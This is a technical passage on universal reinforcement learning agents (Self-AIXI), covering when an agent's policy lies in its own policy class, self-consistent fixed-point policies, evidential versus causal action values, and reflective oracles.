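Suppose again that the agent knows R always gives reward 1 and L always gives 0, but now its class P contains every computable policy with positive weight, and its discount factor is 0.4. Pressing R adds 0.6 to the value immediately, and later rewards can make a difference of at most 0.4, whatever ζ forecasts. The agent therefore presses R after every history. This policy is computable, so P contains π_S and the agent learns to predict itself. But ζ is not computable, so it lies outside P. When Catt and colleagues list the limitations of their results, they explain the assumption π_S ∈ P as meaning that the mixture policy is itself in the class, but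 in this example the assumption holds even though the mixture policy ζ is not in P.

The low discount factor matters. With a factor of 0.9, suppose ζ gives nearly all its weight to a policy that makes its first press at random, then presses R forever if that press was L and L forever if it was R. Starting with L is then worth about 0.9 and starting with R about 0.1, so the agent starts with L, the worse button, because its forecast of its own later presses outweighs the certain reward for pressing R.

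An environment can also reward the agent for contradicting its forecast. Let ζ be computable, and let the environment give reward 1 for the button that the contrary policy would press and 0 for the other. This environment is also computable. If the agent knows the environment and has a discount factor of 0.4, then by the calculation above it always presses the rewarded button. So π_S is the contrary policy, ζ does not dominate it, and the class behind ζ does not contain it. Unlike in the case of ties, accepting a small loss does not change this, because the rewarded button is always better by at least 0.2.

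Such environments arise in ordinary games. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ. If the opponent wants a match, it can use the same ζ to predict the agent's move and play the side with the higher predicted probability. The agent then does best by playing the other side.

So for every class with a computable mixture, there is a computable environment in which the agent lies outside the class. The environment depends on the class. For one fixed environment, we may be able to add the missing policy to the class by hand. This is harder in the game, because the opponent's forecasts change along with the class. Leike and colleagues avoid the contradiction by letting answers be random when the two options are exactly balanced.

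### Ordinary classes, from small to large

The table gives the answer for five ordinary classes. "Both buttons known" means the environment in which R always gives 1 and L gives 0, with a discount factor of 0.4.

| Class P | Is ζ in P? | Is π_S in P? |
|---|---|---|
| A finite set of computable policies | Usually not | In some environments |
| All polynomial-time policies | No | With both buttons known, yes; not in every environment |
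| Measures of logarithmic complexity | Yes, by analogy with a claim by Catt and colleagues about environments | Not in every environment |
| All computable policies | No | With both buttons known, yes; no if the agent considers every computable environment |
| All lower semicomputable policies | Yes, with suitable weights | As for computable policies |

A mixture over finitely many candidates usually matches none of them, as with the earlier mixture of "always R" and coin-flipping. The same is true of classes whose members look back only a fixed number of steps. Catt and colleagues mention one such class as a tractable choice for environments, mixed by context-tree weighting. If its members serve as policies, the mixture's forecasts depend on counts from the whole history, while each member uses only a fixed number of recent steps. Whether a small class contains π_S depends on which policies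 are in it and on the rewards.

A class limited to polynomial-time policies also leaves the agent out. These policies have a computable mixture, because a program can run every candidate under a time limit. But if each candidate may use t³ operations at step t, running the first t of them takes about t⁴, and no single polynomial is enough for all polynomial limits. The contrary policy leads to the same result. A polynomial-time ζ that dominated every polynomial-time policy would have to dominate its own contrary policy, which takes hardly any longer to compute than ζ, and this is impossible. Legg's bound uses the same observation about limited time.

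One class does seem to contain its own mixture. Catt and colleagues cite a 1989 paper by Vladimir Vovk for this class, which consists of measures of logarithmic complexity that are computable in polynomial time. They mention it in one sentence, as a class of environments. The same mixture used for policies would still have a contrary policy, which cannot be in the class if the mixture dominates every member. The class must therefore omit some policies that are easy to compute, including π_S when the environment rewards the contrary policy.

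When the policy class P contains all computable policies, the answer depends largely on what the agent knows about its environment. The answer is clearly no if the agent's environment class M also contains every computable environment. The argument adapts the proof that AIXI is not computable. Suppose Self-AIXI breaks ties by a fixed rule and its policy π_S is computable. Then π_S is in P, and M contains an environment that gives reward 0 as long as the agent follows π_S and reward 1 forever after it first deviates. Let w be that environment's weight.

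When the agent faces this environment, its joint forecast of actions and percepts dominates the true history. The probability it assigns to the future continuing in the same way therefore approaches 1, and the value of its next action approaches zero. But the other button is worth at least w, because the hostile environment never loses weight and gives reward 1 after a departure whatever the agent does later. The agent would eventually press the other button, contrary to its own policy. So π_S is not computable, and P does not contain it.

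Catt and colleagues remark that when the class is all computable functions, the mixture is a Solomonoff predictor powerful enough to represent policy evaluation and improvement within itself. The class can represent improvements on any computable forecast, apart from exact ties. But π_S improves on ζ, which is not computable, so the remark does not show that P contains π_S. The agent's forecasts can still succeed in some environments. If the agent settles on pressing R forever in a deterministic environment, some computable policy produces the same presses there, and ζ learns to predict them.

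Replacing ζ with a computable approximation does not solve the problem. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that no computable approximation to Solomonoff prediction matches its long-run behaviour. For policies, any computable approximation has a contrary policy that it never learns to predict.

Unlike the class of computable policies, the class P of lower semicomputable policies contains its own mixture ζ. Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a universal mixture of lower semicomputable environments is itself lower semicomputable if its prior weights are. The same sum works for policies. The diagonal argument does not apply because the contrary policy cannot be approximated from below.

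But the larger class does not help with π_S. A deterministic policy that always acts and is approximable from below is computable, because one can run the approximation until some action's probability passes 1/2. Wyeth and Hutter make the same observation about deterministic environments. The larger class therefore adds only policies that randomise or sometimes fail to act, so it contains a deterministic π_S only if π_S is computable. The hostile-environment argument rules that out, as before.

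The result for ζ also depends on which probabilities must be approximable from below. Catt and colleagues' formula multiplies and adds the probabilities of whole action sequences, and ζ is in P if the requirement applies to those probabilities. Leike and colleagues require that the probability of each single action, given the history, be approximable from below. This class is strictly smaller, and a mixture may fall outside it because its probabilities for single actions are ratios of sequence probabilities.

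The same problem arises with classes of policies that are harder to compute. A class of all limit-computable policies would include ε-optimal versions of AIXI, but its mixture is not limit-computable, because for every limit-computable forecaster there is a limit-computable policy that acts contrary to its predictions. An agent that maximises against that mixture is therefore not guaranteed to be limit-computable either.

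Wyeth and Hutter nevertheless write that beliefs satisfying Self-AIXI's realizability assumption are easy to find. Their method relies on reflective oracles, and they leave the proof to a forthcoming paper. A reflective oracle answers questions about the output probabilities of programs that may consult the oracle, so the policies in their class are no longer ordinary programs.

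## Adding the agent's policy to its own class

If a class P leaves out the agent's policy π_S, the obvious repair is to put it in. Catt and colleagues suggest this for Self-AIXI, and write that the same logic applies as when one adds the environment mixture ξ to its own class M. But ξ stays the same when it joins M, whereas adding π_S to P with weight c replaces the forecast ζ with

ζ′ = c · π_S + (1 − c) · ζ,

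where the sum averages the probabilities of whole action sequences. Unless π_S equals ζ, this is a different forecast, and the best actions under it may not be those of the policy just added.

Adding the agent's policy to the class therefore works only if Self-AIXI can still follow that policy once the class contains it. Let ζ₀ be a mixture over the other candidates, and let c be the weight reserved for the agent's policy. A policy π is self-consistent if, after every history, it gives positive probability only to actions that have the highest value under the forecast c · π + (1 − c) · ζ₀. Such a policy is a fixed point, because Self-AIXI can follow it when it is in the class.

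An agent without an explicit self-model has the same problem. AIQI predicts returns directly, but its returns depend on the policy it derives from its predictions. The optimality proof in *A Model-Free Universal AI* therefore assumes that the class of return predictors contains the true distribution of returns under that policy.

### One round with two choices

A small example shows what self-consistency does and does not fix. An agent that knows the rules plays one round without discounting. Action R gives a reward of 0.6 and ends the round. Action L gives no reward and leads to a second choice, in which g gives a reward of 1 and b gives 0. The class contains two policies, each with prior weight 1/2. One flips a fair coin at every choice, and the other is the agent's own policy, whatever that turns out to be.

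No actions follow the second choice, so the agent's policy after L is to play g. The only unknown is the probability p that the agent plays L.

To value L, the agent has to forecast its second choice. Suppose it updates its weights on the action it is considering, as if it had already played L. The coin-flipper plays L with probability 1/2 and the agent's own policy with probability p, so Bayes' rule gives the own policy the weight

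(p/2) / (p/2 + 1/4) = 2p / (2p + 1).

The agent's own policy plays g with certainty and the coin-flipper plays it half the time, so the forecast probability of g after L is (4p + 1) / (4p + 2). This is also the value of L. The agent compares it with 0.6, and three values of p are consistent with the choice the agent then makes.

| Probability of L | Weight on own policy after L | Value of L | Value of R | Reward the agent really expects to earn |
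|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 5/6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1/8 | 1/5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.65 |

If the agent's policy is to play L, then playing L is evidence for that policy. The agent forecasts g with probability 5/6, and L looks better than R.

If the agent's policy is to play R, then playing L would rule that policy out and leave only the coin-flipper. L therefore looks worth 1/2, and the agent plays R. Its forecast is wrong, because it would certainly play g after L, but its policy never plays L. In the earlier example of the room with two levers, a bad forecast kept the agent out of the room. The same thing happens here even though the class contains the agent's true policy, with half of the prior weight.

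With p = 1/8, the two actions look equally good to the agent, so it may randomise. Its comparison of the actions gives it no reason to choose 1/8 over any other probability. That number comes from requiring the forecast to match the policy. This solution is also fragile, because the agent should always play L if p is slightly higher and never play it if p is slightly lower.

The phrase "a coin-flipper and the agent's own policy" thus describes three different classes. In all three, the agent's policy has prior weight 1/2 and is optimal by the agent's own estimates, but the agent's reward varies between classes from 0.6 to 1, so whether a class contains the agent's policy does not determine what the agent does.

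If R's payoff is below 1/2, only L is self-consistent, and if it is above 5/6, only R is. Between these values, all three kinds of solution exist.

Giving the agent's own policy a larger prior does not remove the bad solution. If the coin-flipper has weight 0.01 and the agent's own policy has weight 0.99, R is still self-consistent, because a policy that never plays L gets weight zero after L, however large its prior was. A larger prior does make the solution less robust. With these weights, L would look as good as R if the agent's policy played L with a probability of only about one in 800.

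### Two formulas for the value of an action

The calculation above updated the weights on the action under consideration. The 2023 paper on Self-AIXI contains a second formula that does not. The two can be written side by side:

- Evidential: Q(h, a) = Σ_π ω(π | h a) · Q^π_ξ(h, a)
- Causal: Q(h, a) = Σ_π ω(π | h) · Q^π_ξ(h, a)

Here ω(π | h a) is the weight of π after the usual update on action a.

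Catt and colleagues define the value of an action recursively, as the reward plus the discounted value of the longer history. That history includes the action, so later forecasts take the action into account, which gives the evidential formula. They then state a lemma that the value under a mixture is the weighted average of the candidates' values, and use it to adopt the causal formula as their definition. The lemma is correct for environments, because they assign no probability to actions, so an action by itself doesn't change their weights. It holds for policies only if all candidates with positive weight give the action the same probability.

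Wyeth and colleagues point out the discrepancy and use the evidential formula in their own definition. They think the causal one was probably unintended, since it does not fit the rest of the 2023 paper. The names come from a dispute in decision theory. An evidential decision theorist treats its choice as evidence about the world, while a causal one considers only what the choice causes. Wyeth and colleagues describe an agent with the causal formula as a kind of one-step causal decision theorist. "One-step" fits because the agent ignores only the evidence from the action it is considering and still learns from all its past actions.

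In the example, the causal formula gives the agent's own policy weight 1/2 after L, whatever p is. The value of L is then 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4, which is more than 0.6, so the agent plays L. Playing L is the only self-consistent policy. The causal formula avoids the bad solution because, even for a policy that plays R, it uses what that policy would do after L.

This is not a general advantage. Suppose the class instead holds "play L, then g" and "play R, but play b after L", with weight 1/2 each. Playing L rules out the second policy, so the evidential formula values L at 1. The causal formula values L at only 1/2 because it still includes the second policy's b, even though that policy never plays L. An agent using the causal formula therefore plays R and loses 0.4.

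The causal formula also invalidates a step in the argument that Self-AIXI improves on its forecast. That step requires the best action to be worth at least as much as the behaviour ζ predicts. In the class that contains "play L, then g" and the coin-flipper, the first policy earns 1. The coin-flipper earns 0.6 half the time and averages 0.5 the other half, for an overall average of 0.55. The predicted behaviour is therefore worth 0.775. Under the causal formula, the best action is worth only 0.75, so the inequality fails. Under the evidential formula, it is worth 5/6, and the inequality always holds because the action values averaged under ζ equal the value of ζ.

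The evidential formula needs only the forecast ζ, while the causal formula also depends on which candidates make up ζ, including what they would do after actions they never take. Two classes can therefore give every action sequence the same probability and still lead a causal agent to different choices. Wyeth and colleagues' definition does not require ζ to be an explicit weighted average, so only the evidential formula suits it.

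Meulemans and colleagues also condition on the action, partly because predictive models in machine learning estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily represent interventions. Their agents predict percepts and actions jointly, so an action can also change their predictions about the environment. Self-AIXI keeps ξ and ζ separate, and under either formula it learns nothing about the environment from its own action.

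### When adding the policy leaves it unchanged

With the causal formula, adding the agent's policy to its class can change that policy. If the class initially holds only the coin-flipper, L is worth 1/2, so the agent's policy is to play R, and to play g if it ever gets past L. Adding this policy with weight 1/2 raises the value of L to 3/4, and the agent switches to L. The class then contains the agent's old policy but not its new one. In this example, also adding "play L, then g" puts the agent's current policy in the class, because L remains the better choice.

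With the evidential formula, the same addition changes nothing, and this holds well beyond the example. Suppose that ζ gives every history positive probability and that π_S is deterministic. Add π_S to the class and compare the action values before and after, at any history that π_S can produce:

1. Any action other than the one π_S takes contradicts π_S. Its weight falls to zero, the forecast after that action is the old ζ, and the value of the action is unchanged.
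2. After the action that π_S does take, the new forecast is a weighted average of π_S and the old ζ.
3. Following π_S is worth at least as much as following ζ. At each step, π_S takes an action whose value is at least the average under ζ, and these gains carry through to the total.
4. So the value of the action that π_S takes can only rise. It was the best action before, and it still is.

π_S has zero weight at histories it cannot produce, so adding it to the class changes nothing there either. The old π_S therefore remains a policy of Self-AIXI for the enlarged class, which contains it.

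For a single deterministic agent that uses the evidential formula, the assumption π_S ∈ P is easy to satisfy, because any class that includes a coin-flipping policy needs only one addition. But the addition preserves the agent's earlier behavior, including its mistakes. In the example, the resulting agent plays R and earns 0.6 when it could earn 1. If P was the class of all computable policies, the added policy may be harder to compute than any other member, so the class would no longer consist of policies of one kind. The addition also works for only one specification of the agent, because π_S can change with the prior weights, the discount factor and, as Meulemans and colleagues note of such agents, the planning method.

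The argument also requires the agent to rule out π_S after doing something else, but it cannot rule out a policy that explores. Suppose the agent plays a random action one time in ten, as in the variant of Self-AIXI that *A Model-Free Universal AI* analyses. If its class holds only the coin-flipper, it plays R except when it explores, so it plays L with probability 0.05. If we add this policy to the class with weight 0.99, playing L lowers the policy's weight only to 0.91. L is then worth about 0.91, and the agent switches to L. Exploration removes the bad solution here, but the switch changes the agent's policy, so the class no longer contains it unless we add the new one.

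Exploration does not always remove it. With the original weights of 1/2 each, an exploring agent that prefers R remains self-consistent at every exploration rate. At a rate of 0.4, which is the most favourable to L, L is worth only 0.586. If the agent explores less, the weight of its own policy after L is smaller, and if it explores more, its play after L is less reliable. (All this concerns one round. In repeated rounds, the agent also learns from the times it explored, which is a matter for the section on guarantees.)

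### Two agents that add each other's policies

With two agents, adding a policy to one agent's class can change the behaviour that the other has to predict. Meulemans and colleagues consider two players who know the rules of their game but not each other's policies. Each has a class of candidate policies for the other and computes a best response to its mixture over that class. If the first player's best response is missing from the second player's class, one can add it. But this changes the second player's mixture, so its best response may change too, and the new response may be missing from the first player's class. Adding it there changes the first player's mixture, and the cycle can continue. Meulemans and colleagues conclude that the class has to be a fixed point, already rich enough to contain the agents that are optimal with respect to it.

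One round of matching pennies shows that such a loop need not end. The first player wants the coins to match, and the second wants them to differ. Each player's list of the other's policies starts with only "play heads", so the first player plays heads and the second plays tails. Both then revise, giving weight 0.9 to the other's latest policy and 0.1 to the rest of the list. The first player now expects tails and plays tails, while the second expects heads and keeps playing tails. Further revisions take the pair to tails and heads, then heads and heads, then back to heads and tails, and the cycle repeats.

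No pair of deterministic policies is stable here, because one player always wants to switch. A stable pair does exist if the players can randomise. Suppose each player's class contains "play heads" with weight 0.1 and the other player's actual policy with weight 0.9, and both play heads with probability 4/9. Each then expects the other to play heads with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 4/9 = 1/2. This makes each player indifferent between heads and tails, so playing heads with probability 4/9 is a best response.

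The two examples differ in the direction of the feedback. In the one-round problem, a policy that plays L makes L look better, so there are several solutions. In matching pennies, when a player becomes more likely to play heads, the opponent's response makes heads worse, and the only solution is mixed.

### Why a self-consistent policy exists

A solution exists in all these cases by a theorem that Shizuo Kakutani proved in 1941 and that John Nash used to show that games have equilibria. The theorem concerns a rule that assigns to each point x of a set a non-empty collection B(x) of points in the same set. If the set is compact and convex, each collection is convex, and the rule has no sudden gaps in a sense explained below, then some point x belongs to its own collection B(x).

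Here the points are policies. For a policy π, let B(π) be the set of policies that take only actions that are best under the forecast c · π + (1 − c) · ζ₀. A policy π is self-consistent if it belongs to B(π). The conditions hold for the following reasons.

*The set of policies is convex and compact.* A policy assigns each history a probability distribution over actions. Averaging two policies history by history gives another policy, so the set is convex. (This average is not a Bayesian mixture, whose weights change as the agent acts.) The set is compact because every infinite sequence of policies has a subsequence whose probabilities converge at every history. Kakutani's original theorem covers only finite-dimensional sets, and this set has infinitely many dimensions because there are infinitely many histories. In 1952, Ky Fan and Irving Glicksberg extended the theorem to spaces that include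 this one.

*The sets of best responses are non-empty and convex.* There are finitely many actions, so at least one is best after each history. If two policies use only best actions, so does their average. Randomised policies are needed here because deterministic policies do not form a convex set, and there may be no solution among them, as in matching pennies.

*B has a closed graph.* If policies π₁, π₂, … converge to π, and policies σₙ from B(πₙ) converge to σ, then σ must belong to B(π). This follows if the action values change continuously with π. An action that is strictly worse than another under π is then also strictly worse under πₙ for large n, so σₙ gives it probability zero, and so does σ.

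Continuity requires every history to have positive probability. The forecast after a history is the probability of the longer sequence divided by the probability of the history. Both change continuously with π, but their ratio can jump where the denominator is zero. In the one-round example, if the class held only the agent's own policy, its weight after L would be 1 for every positive p and undefined at p = 0. With the coin-flipper in the class, the weight is 2p / (2p + 1), which falls smoothly to zero as p does. Meulemans and colleagues call the requirement that every history have positive probability a "grain of uncertainty" and note that one uniformly random hypothesis is enough to meet it. Discounting preserves continuity over an infinite future, because rewards beyond a distant enough step change the value by an arbitrarily small amount.

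In the one-round example, B assigns "never L" to every p below 1/8, "always L" to every p above 1/8, and every probability from 0 to 1 to p = 1/8. The three solutions are the values of p that belong to the sets B assigns to them. Kakutani's theorem guarantees at least one such value but doesn't determine how many there are or which of them is good for the agent.

The same proof works for the causal formula, for agents that explore at a fixed rate, and for two players, where a point is a pair of policies. It doesn't depend on how hard the policies in ζ₀ are to compute, so the initial class can be all computable policies.

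### Why the proof is not an algorithm

The proof gives no method for finding a self-consistent policy. The natural procedure is to compute a best response, add it to the class and repeat, but this may cycle forever, as in matching pennies.

Computability theory gives a more precise reason. Kakutani's theorem generalises Brouwer's, which says that every continuous function from a cube to itself has a fixed point, meaning a point that the function maps to itself. *Connected Choice and the Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem* (Brattka, Le Roux and colleagues, 2012) shows that in two or more dimensions, finding a fixed point is computably equivalent to Weak Kőnig's Lemma, the problem of finding an infinite path through an infinite tree with at most two branches at each node. This means that a program can translate instances and solutions of each problem into those of the other. Some of these trees are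 computable but have no computable infinite path, so some computable functions on a square have no computable fixed point.

Finding a fixed point can be hard even when the function does not change very fast. Brattka and colleagues consider Lipschitz functions, for which the distance between two outputs is at most a constant times the distance between the inputs. If the constant is below 1, applying the function repeatedly leads to the fixed point. They show that for any constant above 1, finding a fixed point is as hard as it is for continuous functions in general.

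These results concern arbitrary continuous functions, and best responses are a special case that may be easier. The one-round example can be solved by hand, and a single deterministic agent with the evidential formula can keep the policy it already has. But this policy may be incomputable, since finding it requires comparing values that may be exactly equal, under forecasts that may also be incomputable. The existence proof therefore gives no upper bound on how hard the added policy is to compute.

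The proof also yields only one policy for one agent, or one set of policies for a fixed group of players, and each new game or prior needs a new fixed point. Reflective oracles rely on a similar fixed-point argument, but the fixed point is an oracle that any program can query, so the same oracle works for every agent that uses it.

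## Policy classes built with a reflective oracle

A self-consistent policy solves the problem for one agent with one prior, while a reflective oracle solves it for every program that can query the oracle. The policies of these programs form a class that contains its own mixture ζ and a version of Self-AIXI's policy π_S.

In computability theory, an oracle is a hypothetical subroutine that answers questions no program can answer, such as whether a given program halts. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, explains that an ordinary oracle only moves the difficulty up a level. Any deterministic oracle A defines a class of semimeasures, those that programs using A can approximate from below. Programs using A can approximate the forecasts of the universal predictor for this class, but they cannot bound the error. A stronger oracle, which decides whether programs using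 A halt, makes these forecasts computable. But it also enlarges the class, and the predictor for the enlarged class has the same limitation relative to the stronger oracle.

A reflective oracle can avoid this because it may reply at random. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced it for game theory in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). They wanted to treat players as ordinary parts of the world, but if two players each predict the other by running its program, both programs loop forever. A halting oracle doesn't solve this, because a machine that uses one can predict ordinary programs but not, in general, other machines with the same oracle.

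In the same year, Benja Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor used the new oracle to build variants of Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI. In 2016, Leike and colleagues showed that a program can approximate one such oracle in the limit, and used the oracle to construct a large class with a grain of truth. Wyeth and colleagues extended the oracle to any finite set of actions and applied it to Self-AIXI.

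### The query and the consistency rule

A probabilistic Turing machine is a program that can flip fair coins. Here, each machine takes a history h as input and either outputs one action or runs forever. λ_T(a | h) is the probability that machine T outputs action a on input h.

An oracle machine can also query an oracle O. A query consists of a machine T, a history h, an action a and a rational number p, and it asks whether T outputs a after h with probability above p. The oracle replies 1 for yes and 0 for no. Its replies may be random, with a fresh draw for each call. T may use O as well, so the oracle's replies can affect the probabilities that the queries are about.

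The oracle is reflective if its replies fit the behaviour of the machines that use it. For every machine T and history h, there must be numbers q_a, one for each action, that meet three conditions:

1. The numbers q_a sum to 1.
2. Each q_a is at least the probability that T, using O, outputs a after h.
3. The oracle replies 1 if p < q_a and 0 if p > q_a.

If p equals q_a, the oracle may reply 0 or 1, with any probability. If T always outputs an action, its probabilities sum to 1, so q_a is the probability of a. For example, suppose such a T presses R with probability 1/3. The oracle must reply 1 when p is 0.33 and 0 when p is 0.34, but it may give either reply when p is exactly 1/3.

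### A machine that does the opposite

The diagonal argument seems to rule out a reflective oracle. Suppose a machine C obtains its own source code and asks the oracle whether C presses R with probability above 1/2. C presses L if the oracle returns 1 and R if it returns 0.

Let z be the probability that the oracle replies 1. Then C presses R with probability 1 − z.

- If z is below 1/2, C presses R with probability above 1/2, so the oracle must always reply 1. That makes z equal to 1, a contradiction.
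- If z is above 1/2, C presses R with probability below 1/2, so the oracle must always reply 0. That makes z equal to 0, again a contradiction.
- If z is 1/2, C presses R with probability exactly 1/2. The rule then allows any z, including 1/2.

Every reflective oracle must therefore reply 1 or 0 to this query with probability 1/2 each. Meulemans and colleagues call C a "liar" machine, after the liar paradox. The same reasoning gives the replies for other machines that ask about themselves:

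| What the machine does | Threshold p | Probability that the oracle replies 1 | Probability that the machine presses R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the opposite of the reply | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Does the opposite of the reply | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Sends the query three times and presses R only if all replies are 0 | 1/2 | about 0.21 | 1/2 |
| Presses R if the reply is 1 and L if it is 0 | 1/2 | 0, 1/2 or 1 | the same number |

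A machine can't make the oracle wrong by repeating the query. If it makes a limited number of calls, its probability of pressing R is a polynomial in the reply probabilities. That probability is therefore continuous and can't jump over the threshold, so there is always some z at which it equals the threshold or at which a definite reply is correct. The last row shows that the rule may allow several possibilities, and different reflective oracles can realise different ones.

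### Completing machines that may never answer

The earlier example program outputs L with probability 1/2, outputs R with probability 1/4, and otherwise loops forever. The consistency rule requires the oracle to assign L and R probabilities that sum to 1, with at least 1/2 for L and at least 1/4 for R. The oracle can therefore give L any probability from 1/2 to 3/4. Assigning the missing probability is called completion. The oracle treats an invalid action the same way as no output.

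The oracle's numbers for each program and history are fixed, so every machine that queries the oracle about that program gets replies based on the same completed policy.

Leike and colleagues used a looser rule, under which the oracle may reply at random for every p in the gap, here from 1/2 to 3/4, rather than only at a single point. A machine that searches for the completed probability may then get different results on different runs, so they define the completed probability as the expected result. Wyeth and colleagues require a single crossing point because the looser rule does not easily extend to three or more actions.

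Completion also explains why a reflective oracle need not solve the halting problem. Take a machine that presses R if program p halts and otherwise runs forever. If p halts, the number for R is 1. If p never halts, the machine never outputs anything, and the oracle may also set the number for R to 1. A reply of 1 therefore doesn't show whether p halts. Leike and colleagues prove that no machine can decide halting correctly with every reflective oracle.

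### Finding a probability without running the machine

A machine can find q_a by binary search. Suppose the number for R is 0.7. The machine first sends a query with p = 0.5 and gets 1, so the number is at least 0.5. It then gets 0 with p = 0.75, 1 with 0.625, 1 with 0.6875, and 0 with 0.71875. These five queries show that the number lies between 0.6875 and 0.71875. Each further query halves the interval, so twenty queries in total locate the number to within one millionth.

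If a query tests the exact number, the oracle may answer randomly. Either answer leaves the number at one end of the remaining interval, so the search still converges to it.

The searcher needs only the text of T and never runs it. Two players can therefore avoid simulating each other endlessly, because each can find the other's probabilities by querying the oracle about the other's program, even if that program makes queries about the first player. The search also works for machines that never halt, and in that case it finds the completed probability.

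The search can never confirm that the number is exactly 0.7, because no finite set of replies can separate 0.7 from a number that differs at a later digit. This limit keeps the oracle consistent, because a machine could contradict a forecast of exactly 1/2 only if it could recognise one, and the oracle may reply at random when asked to compare that forecast with 1/2.

A machine can also act according to the probabilities it finds. It draws a random number between 0 and 1 digit by digit while narrowing the search interval, and presses R once the number is certain to be below the interval or L once it is certain to be above. With probability 1, this takes finitely many steps. Machines with the oracle can therefore both estimate and sample from any completed policy. Without an oracle, a program can sample from a policy that sometimes fails to act, but it may be unable to estimate that policy's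 probabilities to a known precision.

### Why a reflective oracle exists

Fallenstein and colleagues' proof that reflective oracles exist uses the same infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem as the proof that self-consistent policies exist. Each point in the set used in this proof specifies a reply probability for every query and a probability distribution over actions for every machine. Fallenstein and colleagues treat the contents of a machine's memory as part of the machine, so one step of computation turns a machine T into another machine N.

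The proof defines a rule that takes one such point and returns the set of points that fit it. The reply to a query must be 1 or 0 when the machine's listed probability is above or below p, and any reply fits when the two are equal. The distribution for T depends on what T does next:

- If T outputs an action, that action has probability 1.
- If T takes an ordinary step and becomes N, T has the distribution listed for N.
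- If T flips a coin, T has the average of the distributions listed for the two possible results.
- If T queries the oracle, T has the average of the distributions that follow the replies 1 and 0, weighted by the listed reply probabilities.
- If T stops without a valid action, any distribution fits.

The set of points is convex and compact, and the set of points that fit any given point is also convex. The rule has a closed graph because any reply probability from 0 to 1 is allowed when a machine's probability equals the threshold. Kakutani's theorem then gives a point that fits itself, whose reply probabilities define the oracle.

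Induction on the number of steps n shows that, at the fixed point, the distribution listed for T gives each action at least the probability that T outputs it within n steps. This holds for every n, so it also holds for T's total output probability, as the consistency rule requires. If T loops forever, the conditions only require the machines along the loop to have the same distribution, which can be anything. The oracle uses this freedom in completion.

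For a finite set of queries, Fallenstein and colleagues also construct the replies from a game. Suppose the queries concern n machines that call the oracle only about one another, at most B times each. The game then has n(2B + 1) players with two choices each, and any Nash equilibrium gives consistent replies. The game for the liar machine has three players. An algorithm for finding equilibria can therefore compute the replies for such a finite set, but not for all queries at once.

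### An oracle that a program can approximate

The fixed-point proof doesn't show how hard a reflective oracle is to compute. Leike and colleagues showed that at least one is limit-computable.

Their proof describes a program that lists all queries in a fixed order. At level k, it guesses the reply probabilities for the first k queries, rounded to multiples of 2⁻ᵏ, and uses these guesses to run each query's machine for k steps. It stops any machine that sends a query outside the first k, and it slightly lowers the probability of every reply to allow for rounding, so it can only underestimate the machines' output probabilities. If a machine's measured probability of outputting 1 is above the query's threshold p, but the guessed probability of replying 1 is less than 1, the program rejects the guess. It makes a similar check for replies of 0.

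When a guess passes, the program moves to level k + 1, where it adds one query and may change each earlier probability by at most 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹. If no extension passes, the program goes back and tries another guess. At least one path never ends, because rounding the replies of a true reflective oracle, which exists by the fixed-point proof, gives guesses that pass at every level. Each level has finitely many guesses, so the program returns to each level only finitely often and eventually settles on one infinite path. The reply probabilities converge along this path, and Leike and colleagues prove that the limits form a reflective oracle.

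This proves computability in principle but is not a practical method. With two actions, there are 25 possible guesses at level 2 and about 10³⁰ at level 10. The program also gives no error bound, because a path that has passed a million levels may still fail at the next.

Every policy that uses this oracle is limit-computable too. Wyeth and Hutter consider this a major advantage of the version of AIXI built on reflective oracles. This version has a randomised anytime algorithm, whereas exact AIXI is not even limit-computable. They see its need for unlimited computation as its main limitation.

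### The class of oracle-computable policies

For a reflective oracle O, a policy belongs to the class P_O if some machine with access to O, after every history, outputs each action with the probability that the policy gives it. Wyeth and colleagues write this class with a superscript O and the subscript "refl".

A program can list the whole class by listing all oracle machines, each of which O completes into a policy. Completion doesn't change a machine that always acts, so every policy in P_O appears on the list. Conversely, every completed policy is in P_O, because an oracle machine can find the policy's probabilities by binary search and sample from them. The class of all computable policies has no such list.

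For any reflective oracle O, the class P_O contains every policy whose probabilities an ordinary program can estimate, as well as some that no ordinary program can estimate. If O is limit-computable, so is every policy in P_O.

P_O is also closed under computable changes. For example, if it contains ζ, it also contains the policy that presses R at every tenth step and otherwise follows ζ's forecasts. Kusum proves the corresponding result for predicting binary sequences, that a hypothesis is in the class if a program can compute it from the forecasts of another hypothesis in the class. Some computable changes are attempts to contradict the forecast.

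### Choosing between two actions with one query

Exact ties make it hard for an ordinary program to choose the best action, and the oracle removes this difficulty. Fallenstein and colleagues used the oracle this way for a single choice, and Leike and colleagues proved that it also works for optimal policies over a whole history.

Suppose an agent has to choose between R and L after history h. Define a machine E that outputs 1 with probability

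(Q(h, R) − Q(h, L) + 1) / 2

and 0 otherwise. This lies between 0 and 1 because both action values do, and it is above 1/2 exactly when R is better. The agent sends a single query, asking whether E outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, and presses R if the reply is 1 and L if it is 0. If R is better by only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the reply is still 1 with certainty. If the two are exactly equal, the reply may be random, but then either button is optimal.

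For Self-AIXI, E can sample futures instead of computing the two values. It simulates one future that starts with R, drawing later actions from ζ and percepts from ξ, and stopping after each step with probability 1 − γ. The expected reward at the last simulated step is exactly Q(h, R). E does the same for L and then outputs 1 with probability (r_R − r_L + 1)/2, where r_R and r_L are the rewards at the last step of each simulation. With a discount factor of 0.9, each simulated future lasts ten steps on average. One sample of each future is weak evidence about which button is better, but the oracle's answer depends on E's exact output probability, which averages over all possible futures.

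In the earlier example with a randomly chosen program, no computable policy always picks the better button. An agent with the oracle does, and it can do so without learning whether the program halts, because it may press either button when the two are equally good.

With more than two actions, the agent compares the first two, then the better of them with the third, and so on. Four actions require three queries.

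### A mixture that belongs to its own class

Self-AIXI also needs a forecaster ζ that dominates P_O. This is easy if the prior weights sum to 1 and a program can estimate them, because a machine with the oracle can then estimate the mixture's forecasts, so the mixture is itself in P_O.

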